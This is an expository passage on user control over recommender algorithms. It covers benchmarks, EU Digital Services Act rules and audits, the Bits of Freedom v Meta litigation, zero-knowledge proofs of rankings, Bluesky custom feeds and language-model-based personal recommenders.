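Tests of individual buttons are hard to compare across platforms. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general benchmark, CtrlBench-Rec, that measures how well a recommender responds to deliberate guidance. Its three tasks are finding items in a chosen category, shifting recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests, and getting away from popular items.

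The benchmark uses public data on films from MovieLens and toys from Amazon, and its guidance consists of clicks by simulated users. It doesn't test control buttons or live platforms. Each simulated user is an agent run by a language model, and sees only the lists it gets, as a real user would. The researchers start with 100 agents, group those with similar tastes and behaviour, have each group discuss its experience, and then merge each group into one agent with a combined profile. After two rounds, about 26 agents remain.

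The researchers measured the effect of the guidance by comparing these agents with others that clicked at random. On the film data, they tested five recommenders for 20 rounds. Depending on the recommender, the 26 guided agents together found 3.7% to 27.4% of the target films, while 26 random clickers found 2.9% to 23.4%. Guidance increased the number of films found in every recommender, by 17% to 67%. The effect was real but not large, and in all five recommenders 100 random clickers found more target films than the 26 guided agents did.

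In a longer test of 200 rounds, the guided agents found about 55% of the target items before levelling off. This plateau suggests that many items are very hard to reach. Zhou and colleagues treat the figure as a strict upper limit on what anyone could find, but a failed search from the outside can't prove that any item is unreachable. An item also counted as found if any agent found it, so one person would probably find far fewer.

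Rare items were especially hard to reach. Film noir makes up only 1.1% of the films, and after 20 rounds the agents had found 6.8% of it (three of 44 films). They had found a similarly low 6.4% of romantic films (about 30 of 471), although that genre is much larger. The researchers think this is because romantic films vary so much that the recommender does not represent the category clearly. A simpler explanation for much of it may be the genre's size, since the same number of clicks covers a smaller share of a larger genre.

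Guidance worked better at changing interests. When agents began with a strong preference for something other than their target, the old interest dominated at first but gave way after about nine rounds. The formula for this measure averages the items an agent clicked on, not everything the system offered, so the score could rise partly because the agent chose better from its lists, even if the lists hardly changed. On the third task, guided agents found unpopular films faster at first, but after 40 rounds they had still found few and were only slightly ahead of the random clickers.

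CtrlBench-Rec is most useful for comparing recommenders, since the same agents can try to steer each one. It is less informative about ordinary users, because to steer a feed this way they would have to click on things for the effect on later recommendations, whether or not they wanted to watch them.

### How many people find and use the controls

In Liu and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of those who knew, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of all respondents. They gave its effectiveness an average rating of 3.42 out of 5.

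This doesn't contradict the common finding that only a small minority adopt such controls, because having used a control once is different from using it regularly. The rate also depends on who is asked and how prominent the control is. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, about 30% of people with a slider moved it, although it was clearly visible near the top of the page. Similarly, about a quarter of MovieLens users switched algorithms. In the smaller follow-up experiments, where regular Twitter users browsed their own feeds, more than 60% used the slider. People may be more willing to adjust a feed they care about.

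Platforms often make their controls hard to find. On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach "Not interested". Mozilla tested a more convenient, one-click button on YouTube. Volunteers who had it gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for volunteers who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. The button didn't reduce the number of videos people watched, which suggests that a more visible control wouldn't drive viewers away.

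Teenagers are a particular concern because about one in five in the United States say they use some social media platform "almost constantly". *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, published by the Annenberg School for Communication in November 2026, describes doctoral student Cameron Moy's review of the five platforms most popular with this age group: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy found nine common types of control, but they were quite limited and varied widely between platforms, so a teenager who learns to manage one feed may have to start again on the next.

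Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm in December 2026, as the first part of a legal settlement by Meta, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). Users can check an opt-out from personalised ranking more easily than most controls, at least if the alternative is a chronological feed, because they can see whether the dates are in order. They have no comparable way to check a topic filter. Moy notes that outsiders know little about how platforms label content, so a teenager who filters out dieting can't tell which dieting videos the filter will miss.

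## Legal rights and independent audits

People who can't tell whether a control works have to rely on someone else to make the company offer a working one and to check it. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), usually called the DSA, has rules for both. Five of its articles matter most for user control:

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Most online platforms | No interface design that deceives or manipulates users or seriously impairs their ability to choose freely |
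| 27 | Most online platforms | A plain description of each recommender's "main parameters" and, where there are several options, an easy way to switch between them |
| 37 | The largest platforms and search engines | An audit by an independent firm at least once a year |
| 38 | The largest platforms and search engines | At least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | The largest platforms and search engines | Data for regulators and researchers |

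The largest services are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 23 platforms and two search engines that needed a yearly audit as of 2025.

None of these articles lets an individual user inspect the model. Users get a description and a switch, while auditors and researchers get data. Under Article 72, the European Commission can also order a company to open its databases and algorithms and explain them. (The GDPR's rights to see and correct data apply as well, but they concern the user's data rather than the model.)

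Article 27 requires companies to disclose the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't define these terms. Companies supply their own definitions, so their descriptions can be very general. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares these definitions. TikTok takes "main parameters" to mean broad categories of signals: information about the user, the content and their interactions. These would fit almost any recommender. A company that followed TikTok's definition could leave out details such as the weights in Twitter's 2023 formula, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like.

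Article 38 also doesn't require the alternative feed to be chronological or give users a say in its objective. A list of the most-clicked videos in the country would probably qualify, because everyone there would see the same list.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the option was hard to find. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed*, explains that the apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Users who wanted the other feed therefore had to select it again each time they reopened the app.

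In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and several other organisations complained to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to change the design. When talks failed, it asked the Amsterdam District Court for a quick interim ruling before the Dutch parliamentary elections on October 29.

The court ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. It found that several parts of the apps made the choice of a feed without profiling too hard to reach, in breach of Article 27. It also found that resetting this choice was manipulative under Article 25, because having to choose repeatedly wears people down. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that people who choose such a feed have taken a deliberate step, which they don't reverse just by moving to another part of the app.

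The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persist, including after a user closes and reopens the app, and to make it directly and easily accessible. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

Meta argued that any order should end with the elections, because the matter would then no longer be urgent. It also said that the changes would take six to twelve months, and that the issue belonged to the Commission and European regulators rather than to national courts. Fabbri thinks the two arguments about timing together show that Meta did not intend to comply. That seems too strong, since a company can consistently say that it can't meet a deadline and that the reason for the deadline will soon expire. But Meta made the changes 96 days after the ruling, much sooner than it had estimated.

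The argument for leaving enforcement to regulators has some practical force, because the Commission had published no official interpretation of the duty to offer an accessible choice, and a Dutch court was therefore deciding a question that affects the whole EU. It has little legal force, because the DSA doesn't reserve enforcement for regulators and people can rely on it in national courts.

The lower court had considered the change urgent because of the Dutch elections. On October 28, the day before the elections, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the Dutch voted without the change. Meta introduced the new interface on January 6, 2026, but kept about 4% of users on the old one until at least mid-March, saying it was still fixing bugs.

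The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the ruling on March 10. Meta had by then withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, although it said it would dispute the finding in full proceedings later. The appeal was mostly about urgency and the size of the penalty. The judges held that stopping an ongoing breach is urgent whether or not an election is near. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum penalty of €100 million. The judges doubled the existing maximum to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

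The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that Instagram's small downward arrow was too obscure a sign for a menu of feeds, because it thought most people would recognise the arrow. It didn't decide whether Meta could remove features from the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no formal claim about this. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* reports that people who chose that feed lost direct access to their direct messages. Losing features like this can make a feed unattractive even if the user's choice of it persists.

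Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), and no later ruling is known. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. If Meta wins, those users may be returned to the version offered elsewhere in the EU.

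By August, Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, but Bits of Freedom needed months to establish this. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen to see which worked best. When a tester saw an unexpected screen, it could have been an experiment, a bug or a breach of the orders. Bits of Freedom needed help from users, lawyers and technical experts to check even a switch that anyone can see.

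The case also depended on a fault that users could see without access to the model. When they closed and reopened the app, the profiled feed returned. Reopening the app couldn't show whether a feed labelled as unprofiled ignores the user's profile.

### What the first auditors checked

Auditors are supposed to answer such questions. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that companies must give auditors all relevant data, including data about algorithms.

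Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four public reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. They compared how the auditors had checked users' options for changing the recommender:

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor did | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | The options influenced the main parameters |
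| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Checked that users could find and change the option | The option was available and easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Examined the design of the options and their effect | There was too little evidence that they worked throughout the period |

The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that KPMG found TikTok's options altered the recommender appropriately. But KPMG lacked enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender during the audit period to say that this had been true throughout. The last row therefore does not show that TikTok's options were the worst.

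TikTok's auditor seems to have been the only one to report a gap because it tried to establish whether the options had worked throughout the year. EY's test on YouTube could show only that the options had an effect when EY tried them. Its check on Facebook and Instagram could show even less, because it covered whether options were easy to find and not whether they worked. Neither method could detect an option that had stopped working for part of the year, so missing evidence did not become an issue in EY's audits.

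Companies change their recommenders often, so whether an audit finds a fault can depend on when it tests. Suppose an update stops a user setting from affecting recommendations for 14 days in a 300-day period. A test on one randomly chosen day has about a 5% chance of falling in those two weeks. Tests every 30 days would catch the fault a little under half the time, and tests every 14 days would always catch it. An auditor could instead examine a complete record of changes, if the company has kept one.

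Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative audit conclusions where its auditor admitted it couldn't assess something, while other companies received positive conclusions on thin evidence. If this continues, a more thorough auditor will make its client look worse.

EY's test on YouTube was the most direct of the three, but it only compared recommendations before and after a change. Cloned accounts like those used to test TikTok's "Not interested" button would have given stronger evidence. EY also did not quantify the effect, so an option that changed one video in a hundred could have passed.

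EY's audit of Facebook was weak for a different reason. It used Meta's own definition of "directly and easily accessible", which required intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points. A feed that resets every time the app closes can still have an easy-to-find entry point. Holznagel notes that campaigners had already criticised the resetting, but EY didn't mention it as a problem. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. The Amsterdam court later interpreted the law and found a breach on that basis.

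EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in the audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. A positive opinion therefore gives users little information about the model, even though the auditor had a right to examine it.

Some auditors gave no conclusion on the subjects that most concerned regulators. EY withheld its conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on manipulative design and systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating them and might have contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this omission.

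FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed X's handling of systemic risks during an investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. FTI also cut back some planned tests of the recommender because the experts it needed weren't available. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that criticizes a company can lose it as a client.

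### The second round

Companies published the next audits in late November and early December 2025. KPMG, which reviewed 23 of them, found that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations had fallen from 11% to 6%. On Articles 27 and 38 there were none at all, although KPMG still considered companies too vague about how much weight their parameters get. (KPMG isn't a neutral observer, since it had audited TikTok in the first round.)

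This improvement is hard to interpret. In October 2025, weeks before the reports came out, the Amsterdam court had found Meta in breach of both articles. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion that year because many investigations were still open, and the absence of a negative opinion on an article doesn't mean they gave a positive one.

Auditors and the Commission also reached different conclusions about researchers' access to data. No auditor gave a negative opinion on Article 40 in the second round, but KPMG says that the auditors had done limited testing. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking the rules on access to public data by using "burdensome" procedures (Iyer, 2025, *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing the same kind of access.

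Regulators have been slow but have gone further than most auditors. KPMG counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations by the Commission under the DSA. Three of the investigations had ended. Fabbri reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

### What each kind of access can show

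If a worthless clip keeps ranking first even when a user turns a "worth the time" slider all the way up, the slider may be disconnected, use the wrong quantity, or rely on a poor prediction. Whether an investigator can tell which depends on their access to the system.

Without needing the company's permission, outside auditors can compare cloned accounts with different slider settings. This can show whether the slider does anything, but not whether the model predicts the wrong quantity or predicts the right one badly. Such tests can also expose gaps in the law. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated teenagers on TikTok received no formal advertisements based on profiling, but did receive undisclosed advertising closely matched to their interests, which the legal definition of advertising doesn't cover.

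Published code shows how the parts fit together. An investigator could look for the line that multiplies the user's setting by a prediction called "worth the time". Without the trained parameters, they can't calculate that prediction for the clip, and they can't tell from the name what the company trained the model on. Anyone who studied X's code from September 2025 faced this problem, and also lacked the ranking weights. In August 2026, X's head of product promised a ranker that outsiders can run. Investigators could use it to change one input at a time and see the effect, but they would still have to trust that X's servers run the same ranker.

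Researchers can study real users' experience, which code doesn't contain. Article 40 gives them a way to get public data, and lets vetted researchers who study systemic risks request internal data through a national regulator. The EU's detailed rules, adopted in 2025, list data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests as examples of what can be requested. With predictions and survey answers for several thousand viewings, a researcher could discover that the model gives the clip 0.60 while only 20% of viewers find it worth their time. This would show that the label is misleading, but not why. The company also prepares the data, and may object to requests that would expose trade secrets.

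Someone with full internal access could settle the question by looking at how the company labelled its training examples. If the company counted every finished video as worthwhile, the model is predicting the wrong quantity. They could also find out which videos the system dropped before ranking, and use the logs to check whether the slider worked all year.

But auditors have to be willing to use this access, and the public has to trust their report. A company could also show its auditors one model and serve its users another, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests.

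### Proving a ranking without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check which model produced a ranking while the model stays secret. The technique is called a zero-knowledge proof. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a recommender it could work as follows:

1. **The company commits to a model.** It puts the model's parameters and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can recover the parameters from the string, and the company can't find different parameters that produce the same one.
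2. **It commits to the inputs.** Before showing a feed, it does the same for the user's data and the candidate posts. The user already knows which ranking weights they chose.
3. **It turns the ranking into equations.** A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so most of the equations look like a × b = c. Further equations state that the final list contains exactly the candidate posts, and that no post has a lower score than the one after it.
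4. **It constructs the proof.** The company encodes all the numbers in the calculation as polynomials, in such a way that the equations hold only if certain polynomials are equal. It then answers a challenge about their values at a random point. Random masking keeps these values from revealing the parameters.
5. **The user's device checks the proof.** It needs only the published strings, the user's weights, the list and the proof, and the check takes very little time.

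One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at most at d points. If the degree is a billion and there are 2^250 points to choose from, the chance that a false calculation passes is less than one in 10^60.

In the earlier example with items A, B and C, a user who puts all the weight on "worth the time" should see C, B, A. If the company secretly ranks by clicks and shows A, B, C, it can't produce a valid proof that it used the user's weights. The user can therefore detect that the control isn't connected to the ranking, which they couldn't do from the list alone.

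The proof doesn't detect the other faults. If the company trained the model on finished videos, so that the worthless clip A gets 0.60, the proof for the resulting list of A, C, B is still valid because the model did produce that ranking.

Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) showed in *ZKML* that such proofs are possible for realistic models, including the ranking model whose design Twitter had published. The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model. If a proof took one minute per post, one machine would need more than 28 hours to prove the ranking of 1,700 candidates for a single page of one person's feed.

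A company could avoid most of this by committing to every ranking and proving only a random sample. Someone outside the company would have to pick the sample afterwards, so the company couldn't prepare for it. If 1% of rankings broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. At one minute per post, the 300 proofs would take 8,500 machine-hours, which a large platform could easily supply. The method is much worse at finding rare violations. If one ranking in 10,000 broke the rules, the same sample would include a violation only 3% of the time.

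Even a proof for every page would leave a lot open:

- **The data could be wrong.** The proof shows that the model used the committed data, not that the data describe the user correctly.
- **The candidates could be incomplete.** A video that never reached the ranking stage isn't covered unless the proof also includes retrieval.
- **The screen could show something else.** The company might insert advertisements after the ranking, or its own app might falsely report that the check succeeded. An independent app would be safer.
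- **Different users could get different models.** To rule this out, the company has to publish its commitments where everyone can compare them.

Proofs can also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a company commits to its training data and parameters, then proves that training on those data produced those parameters. Auditors can then ask questions about either, and the company proves that its answers are correct. The method worked for simple recommenders, but the company has to disclose the model's architecture. In principle, the company could prove that the nurse's deleted clicks were not in the data used to train a new model, but this wouldn't rule out its having kept another copy of them.

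Such proofs would reduce the need to trust the company or its auditor about what ran on the servers. Someone would still have to decide what the company should prove and whether a model that passes is good enough.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. In 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Better Feeds*, a report on what US lawmakers and designers could do. The institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* summarises the recommendations as transparency about design, meaningful choices with protective defaults, and publicly audited assessments of long-term effects.

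One clear difference from the European rules is the default, because the DSA lets a platform start everyone on a profiled feed as long as they can leave it. That option does little for people who never open the settings, whereas a protective default would reach them too. The institute doesn't think a chronological feed is the obvious default, since research suggests that such feeds can encourage spam and expose people to more harmful content. It is more interested in ranking by quality, or by whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree.

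To measure long-term effects, the institute favours holdout experiments, in which a company withholds new features from a random group of users for a year or more and compares them with everyone else. If a platform stops sending annoying notifications, people may open the app less in the first month but be more satisfied a year later, and a short test would make the change look like a failure. Most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than three months. Auditors could examine holdout results in a yearly audit under the DSA, but they can't produce them afterwards if the company never set aside a comparison group.

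Congress has considered a closer counterpart to Article 38. Senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021, but it did not become law. It would have required large platforms to offer a version that used personal data only if the user had expressly provided it for that purpose. A feed could use the topics a person had chosen, but not their clicks or anything the platform inferred from them.

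States have gone further for children, and companies have challenged their laws on free-speech grounds. California restricts personalised feeds for minors, and Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) asks a federal court to stop the state from enforcing those restrictions against it. In Europe, Meta's dispute with Bits of Freedom has mainly concerned what the DSA requires and who may enforce it.

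Litigation can also lead to something like an audit. Meta's settlement with a group of states, which led to the algorithm opt-out for American teenagers, requires an independent auditor to oversee compliance, according to the California Attorney General. An auditor who checks only that the opt-out appears in the settings would repeat the weakness of the first audit of Facebook. To find out whether the opt-out works, the auditor will have to test what teenagers see after they use it, and keep testing as Meta changes its apps.

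## Recommenders that run outside the platform

User controls, legal rights and audits all leave the company's own model in place. Another response to a model that users can't inspect is to let them replace it. This idea is usually called middleware, meaning independent services that sit between a platform and its users and rank or moderate content. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives examples from earlier proposals, such as a civil rights organisation that ranks posts by its own values.

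Switching recommenders gives a user a different θ in the formula p = f(x; θ), which no slider or profile editor can do. The new θ may be no easier to read than the old one, though. Someone who leaves one closed feed for another is trusting a different party but still can't see how the ranking works. But a choice of recommenders makes comparison easier, because people can open two feeds that draw on the same posts at the same moment.

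### Bluesky's custom feeds

The social network Bluesky introduced custom feeds in May 2023 and now has more than 45 million users and over 100,000 such feeds. Anyone can run one. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe what happens when a user opens a feed:

1. Bluesky sends a request to the feed operator's server, with a token that identifies the user and the number of posts it wants.
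2. The operator's server returns an ordered list of post identifiers. It can include any post on the network, whether or not the user follows the author.
3. Bluesky fetches the posts, leaves out any that their authors have deleted or its moderation excludes, and displays the rest in its own app.

The operator therefore controls retrieval as well as ranking, unlike a tool that reorders a finished feed. Operators can find candidates by listening to a public stream of all posts, likes and follows.

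| Data | Bluesky | Feed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts, likes, reposts and follows | Yes | Yes |
| Who opens the operator's feed, and when | Yes | Yes |
| What people do with posts in the operator's feed | Yes | Since October 2025 |
| Clicks and views in Bluesky's own Discover feed | Yes | No |
| The rule that selects posts for the operator's feed | Only if published | Yes |

Operators need data on how people react to posts to compete with Discover, and the change in October 2025 gave them more. The change also means that more organisations learn what a person reads. One developer of a popular feed-building tool told Zhou and colleagues that they would rather nobody collected this data, and worried about personalised advertising.

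Most custom feeds use rules far simpler than a neural network, such as including every post with a certain hashtag. Users could easily understand such a rule, but most feeds don't publish theirs, so users have to guess it from the feed's description and posts. Operators have a reason to keep their rules secret, since spammers who know the keywords can add them to their posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing examples of posts that a feed includes and excludes. This would help users understand the rule, although the operator would choose the examples.

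An operator can also change the rule without telling anyone. One of the 24 feed creators in the study turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned in their app. Another creator pointed out that someone with an agenda could secretly buy a feed and fill it with their own content. Nobody audits feeds run by hobbyists, although large platforms in Europe must undergo audits.

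The study also collected data on 88,302 feeds and used likes as a rough measure of subscribers. About 44% had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Some people use feeds without liking them, so these figures understate the audience, but most feeds clearly have few users. Bluesky gives newcomers the Discover feed and acknowledged in *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023) that "defaults are still powerful". Several creators complained that new users don't know custom feeds exist.

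Running a feed also costs money. The developer who was worried about advertising runs a free tool that hosts thousands of feeds, and donations from about 150 supporters no longer cover the server costs. If a volunteer stops running a feed, its users lose it.

### Paper Skygest

Paper Skygest shows Bluesky users posts about academic papers from the accounts they follow, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts research papers or contains at least three keywords typical of announcements of new work. For each user, the software takes up to ten recent qualifying posts from each account they follow and stores the newest 150. It does this every 20 minutes rather than when a user opens the feed, because the calculation often takes more than six seconds and users won't wait that long.

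Greenwood and Garg launched the feed in March 2025 and didn't advertise it or pay anyone to use it. Over the next six months, an average of 1,029 people opened it each day. It received about 5,600 visits a day, excluding a few extremely active accounts, though some of those visits were the app loading the feed in advance. About half of the users they analysed hardly came back after the first week, while the rest kept using it almost as often as they had at first.

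To see whether the feed changed what people engaged with, they compared 796 users' likes in the week before and the week after their first visit. People liked an average of 0.56 more posts about papers in the second week, and the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points. The increase in share makes it less likely that people were simply more active on Bluesky that week, but a growing interest in research could have led them both to try the feed and to like more papers.

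Users were also four times as likely to like the first post in the feed as one that never rose above fifth place. Some of them may have opened the feed because a friend had just posted, so position may not explain the whole difference. But if position explains much of it, a chronological feed isn't neutral, since it favours whoever posted just before the user looked.

Paper Skygest is unusually easy to check. Its code is public, and users can see whether the posts are in order and come from people they follow. They can also look for omissions by finding a recent post about a paper on a followed account and checking that it appears. But users can't inspect the operators' server, so they can't confirm that it runs the published code. This matters because in November 2025 the researchers began showing a random subset of users a different version, which includes reposts.

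The researchers also store the first 30 posts that each user would have seen under alternative rankings, unless the user opts out of the research. This lets them compare a person's actual feed with the alternatives. Users of other platforms can't make this comparison, and outside auditors can only approximate it with cloned accounts.

The feed's first prototype took less than two days to build, but it was slow and could serve only a few people at once. The public version took several months and relies on computing credits from an Amazon research award.

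### A full recommender with visible settings

Paper Skygest can be open because its rule is simple. MySky, another Bluesky feed, has the same stages as a large platform's recommender but still shows them in a settings panel. Users can choose where posts come from, such as accounts they follow or popular posts across the network. MySky then scores each post for predicted engagement and for constructive qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect. The two scores count equally unless the user changes the weights. A panel labelled "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows how each component affected a post's position.

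MySky had over 60,000 daily users in September 2026, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, and all of its software is open source. Users can therefore see the candidate sources, weights and scores, and could discover if a slider was disconnected. They still can't tell what the learned parameters mean. The panel may attribute a post's rank to a high engagement score, but that score comes from comparing two learned vectors whose individual numbers aren't labeled.

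Outsiders can at least test the code, for example by giving it two posts that differ in one respect. People who don't want to rely on MySky's servers can run everything themselves, but doing so costs thousands of dollars a month, so nearly everyone will use the hosted version.

### Building a feed without code

Writing a feed from scratch requires programming, which most people can't do. PILOT, a prototype for Bluesky, puts simpler controls inside the feed itself. In Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, users choose existing feeds as sources, filter posts by author or keyword, and decide how to sort what remains. One sorting option gives each post the priority

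−log(2 + age in hours) + W

where W is the total of the weights the user has attached to the post's authors and keywords. For example, someone interested in human-computer interaction might add 4 to any post that contains "HCI".

This formula has no hidden model, so a user can calculate what a weight does. If the logarithm is natural, a bonus of 1 keeps a post ahead of brand-new posts for about 3.4 hours, and a bonus of 4 keeps it ahead for about four and a half days. Few people would guess this from the numbers alone, so even a completely open formula needs an explanation of its effects.

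The sources may still be closed. If a user selects Discover, PILOT can filter and reorder only the posts Discover supplies. It also sorts posts in batches of 500, so giving a post high priority can't move it into an earlier batch. A preliminary user study suggested that the system increased people's sense of agency and made them think more critically about their feeds.

Filters also need upkeep. Adam Wiggins, who set out to build his own Bluesky recommender, had found from past attempts that adjusting filters by hand as his interests changed was too much work.

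Attie, an app from Bluesky, lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. It uses Anthropic's Claude and was open only to invited users when Bluesky presented it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). One sample request in Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* is for electronic music and experimental sound. By October, Attie could also make polls, quizzes and small games, according to Mitchell's *Bluesky’s Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (2026).

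CTRL-Rec adds a term for the user's request to a platform's existing score, whereas Attie creates a separate feed. If the language model behind such a feed writes a list of keywords and accounts, the user can read and correct it. If the model instead checks every post against the request, the user can read only their own words. Someone who asks for "thoughtful posts about housing" would then have to infer from the results what the model counts as thoughtful.

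### Exploring a service from a user's account

Unlike Bluesky, most services weren't designed to let outsiders rank their content. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only what an ordinary user can see, such as the related items on a product page.

Suppose a user who has asked for a variety of genres opens the page of an action film, and the service suggests ten more action films. A language model reads the titles and picks the one most likely to lead to other genres, perhaps a film that is part horror. The software opens that film's page in the background and adds its ten related films to the candidates. After eight such steps, the model selects ten films from everything collected. It receives only the titles, so it relies on information about the films from its training, although it could also use a search tool.

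Sato tested the method on 100 users from each of three public data sets, with a simple recommender standing in for the service:

| Items | What the user asked for | Service's own list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Five from before 1990, five newer | Met in 0% of cases | Met in 68% |
| Films | As many genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| Music artists | As many genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
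| Household products | Five under $19.99, five at or above it | Met in 16% of cases | Met in 64% |

An earlier agent, iAgent, got the same scores as the service in every test because it only reorders the ten items it receives. AgentRecommender did much better than both, even when limited to one extra page. More pages generally helped, but success on prices levelled off at around 60%, probably because product names are a poor guide to price. An agent on a real shopping site could read the prices from the pages.

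These scores measure whether a list met the request, not whether the items were good. Ten random films would probably cover many genres too. Sato expects the items to be relevant because they are at most eight links from the starting page, but didn't test this.

The method can also choose only from products the service shows. With eight extra pages, it retrieves at most 90 items, about 0.4% of the 23,927 household products. If the service never lists a product as related to anything, the agent won't find it.

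Because the software runs on the user's side, the user can keep a record of every page it opened and every item it rejected. They can also check the result against their request, at least for attributes such as release date. They cannot see why the service links one item to another or why the language model makes its choices. Each list takes eight page visits and nine calls to the model, though Sato suggests reusing pages the user has already visited.

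### Training on the user's own device

The film recommender in *Beyond Centralization* keeps people's viewing history on their devices and trains the model there. It learns from pairs of titles, one that the person watched and one that they didn't. If the model scores these s₁ and s₂, the penalty is

−log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the watched title scores 2 points higher, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Training therefore pushes watched titles up the ranking.

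Each device then sends the changes in its model's parameters, but not the viewing history, to a central server. The server averages the changes from all devices and sends back a shared model. The system limits the size of the changes and adds random noise to make it harder to work out someone's tastes from them. The researchers set the privacy parameter ε to 2. Roughly, this means the presence of a given piece of data can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

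The 22 participants chose from a catalogue of 8,807 titles and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. People who value privacy may like the local-only mode, which stops their device from contributing to the shared model, but a model trained on one person's history can't learn from people with similar tastes. The study compared the personalised and diverse rankings but not the local and shared models. The researchers also logged clicks and changes of settings and stored them encrypted on servers, so some data left the device.

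Unlike most of the other designs, this one gives users a copy of the model. A user with technical skills could change one entry in their history and observe the effect, or calculate which films are reachable. But the design deliberately hides how other participants' data shaped the shared parameters, so neither that user nor an auditor who suspected skewed training data could find this out.

### Language models as personal recommenders

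Lazar and colleagues propose separating the recommender from the platforms more completely. Their recommender is a language-model agent that works for one user. It keeps a description of the user's preferences and values that they can read and correct, along with a record of what they have recently seen. It searches the web for material, judges it against the description and puts together a feed. Instead of checking X for papers on AI, for example, the user could have the agent search research archives, blogs and forums.

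Lazar and colleagues argue for language model agents on grounds of power as well as convenience. Today's recommenders learn what an item is about and who will like it from the behaviour of huge numbers of people, so the company with the most users has the best data. A language model can judge an article by reading it and doesn't get better with every new user, so a small company or an individual could run a good recommender without tracking millions of people. They also expect such agents to make attentional agency easier, since people could say what they want instead of training a feed by scrolling.

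One objection is that a language model is itself a closed system, because the user can read the description of their preferences but not the parameters the model uses to interpret it. The agent can explain its choices, but Lazar and colleagues concede that its explanations don't perfectly reflect how it made them. A user who reads "I left this out because you dislike gossip" can't be sure that this was the reason.

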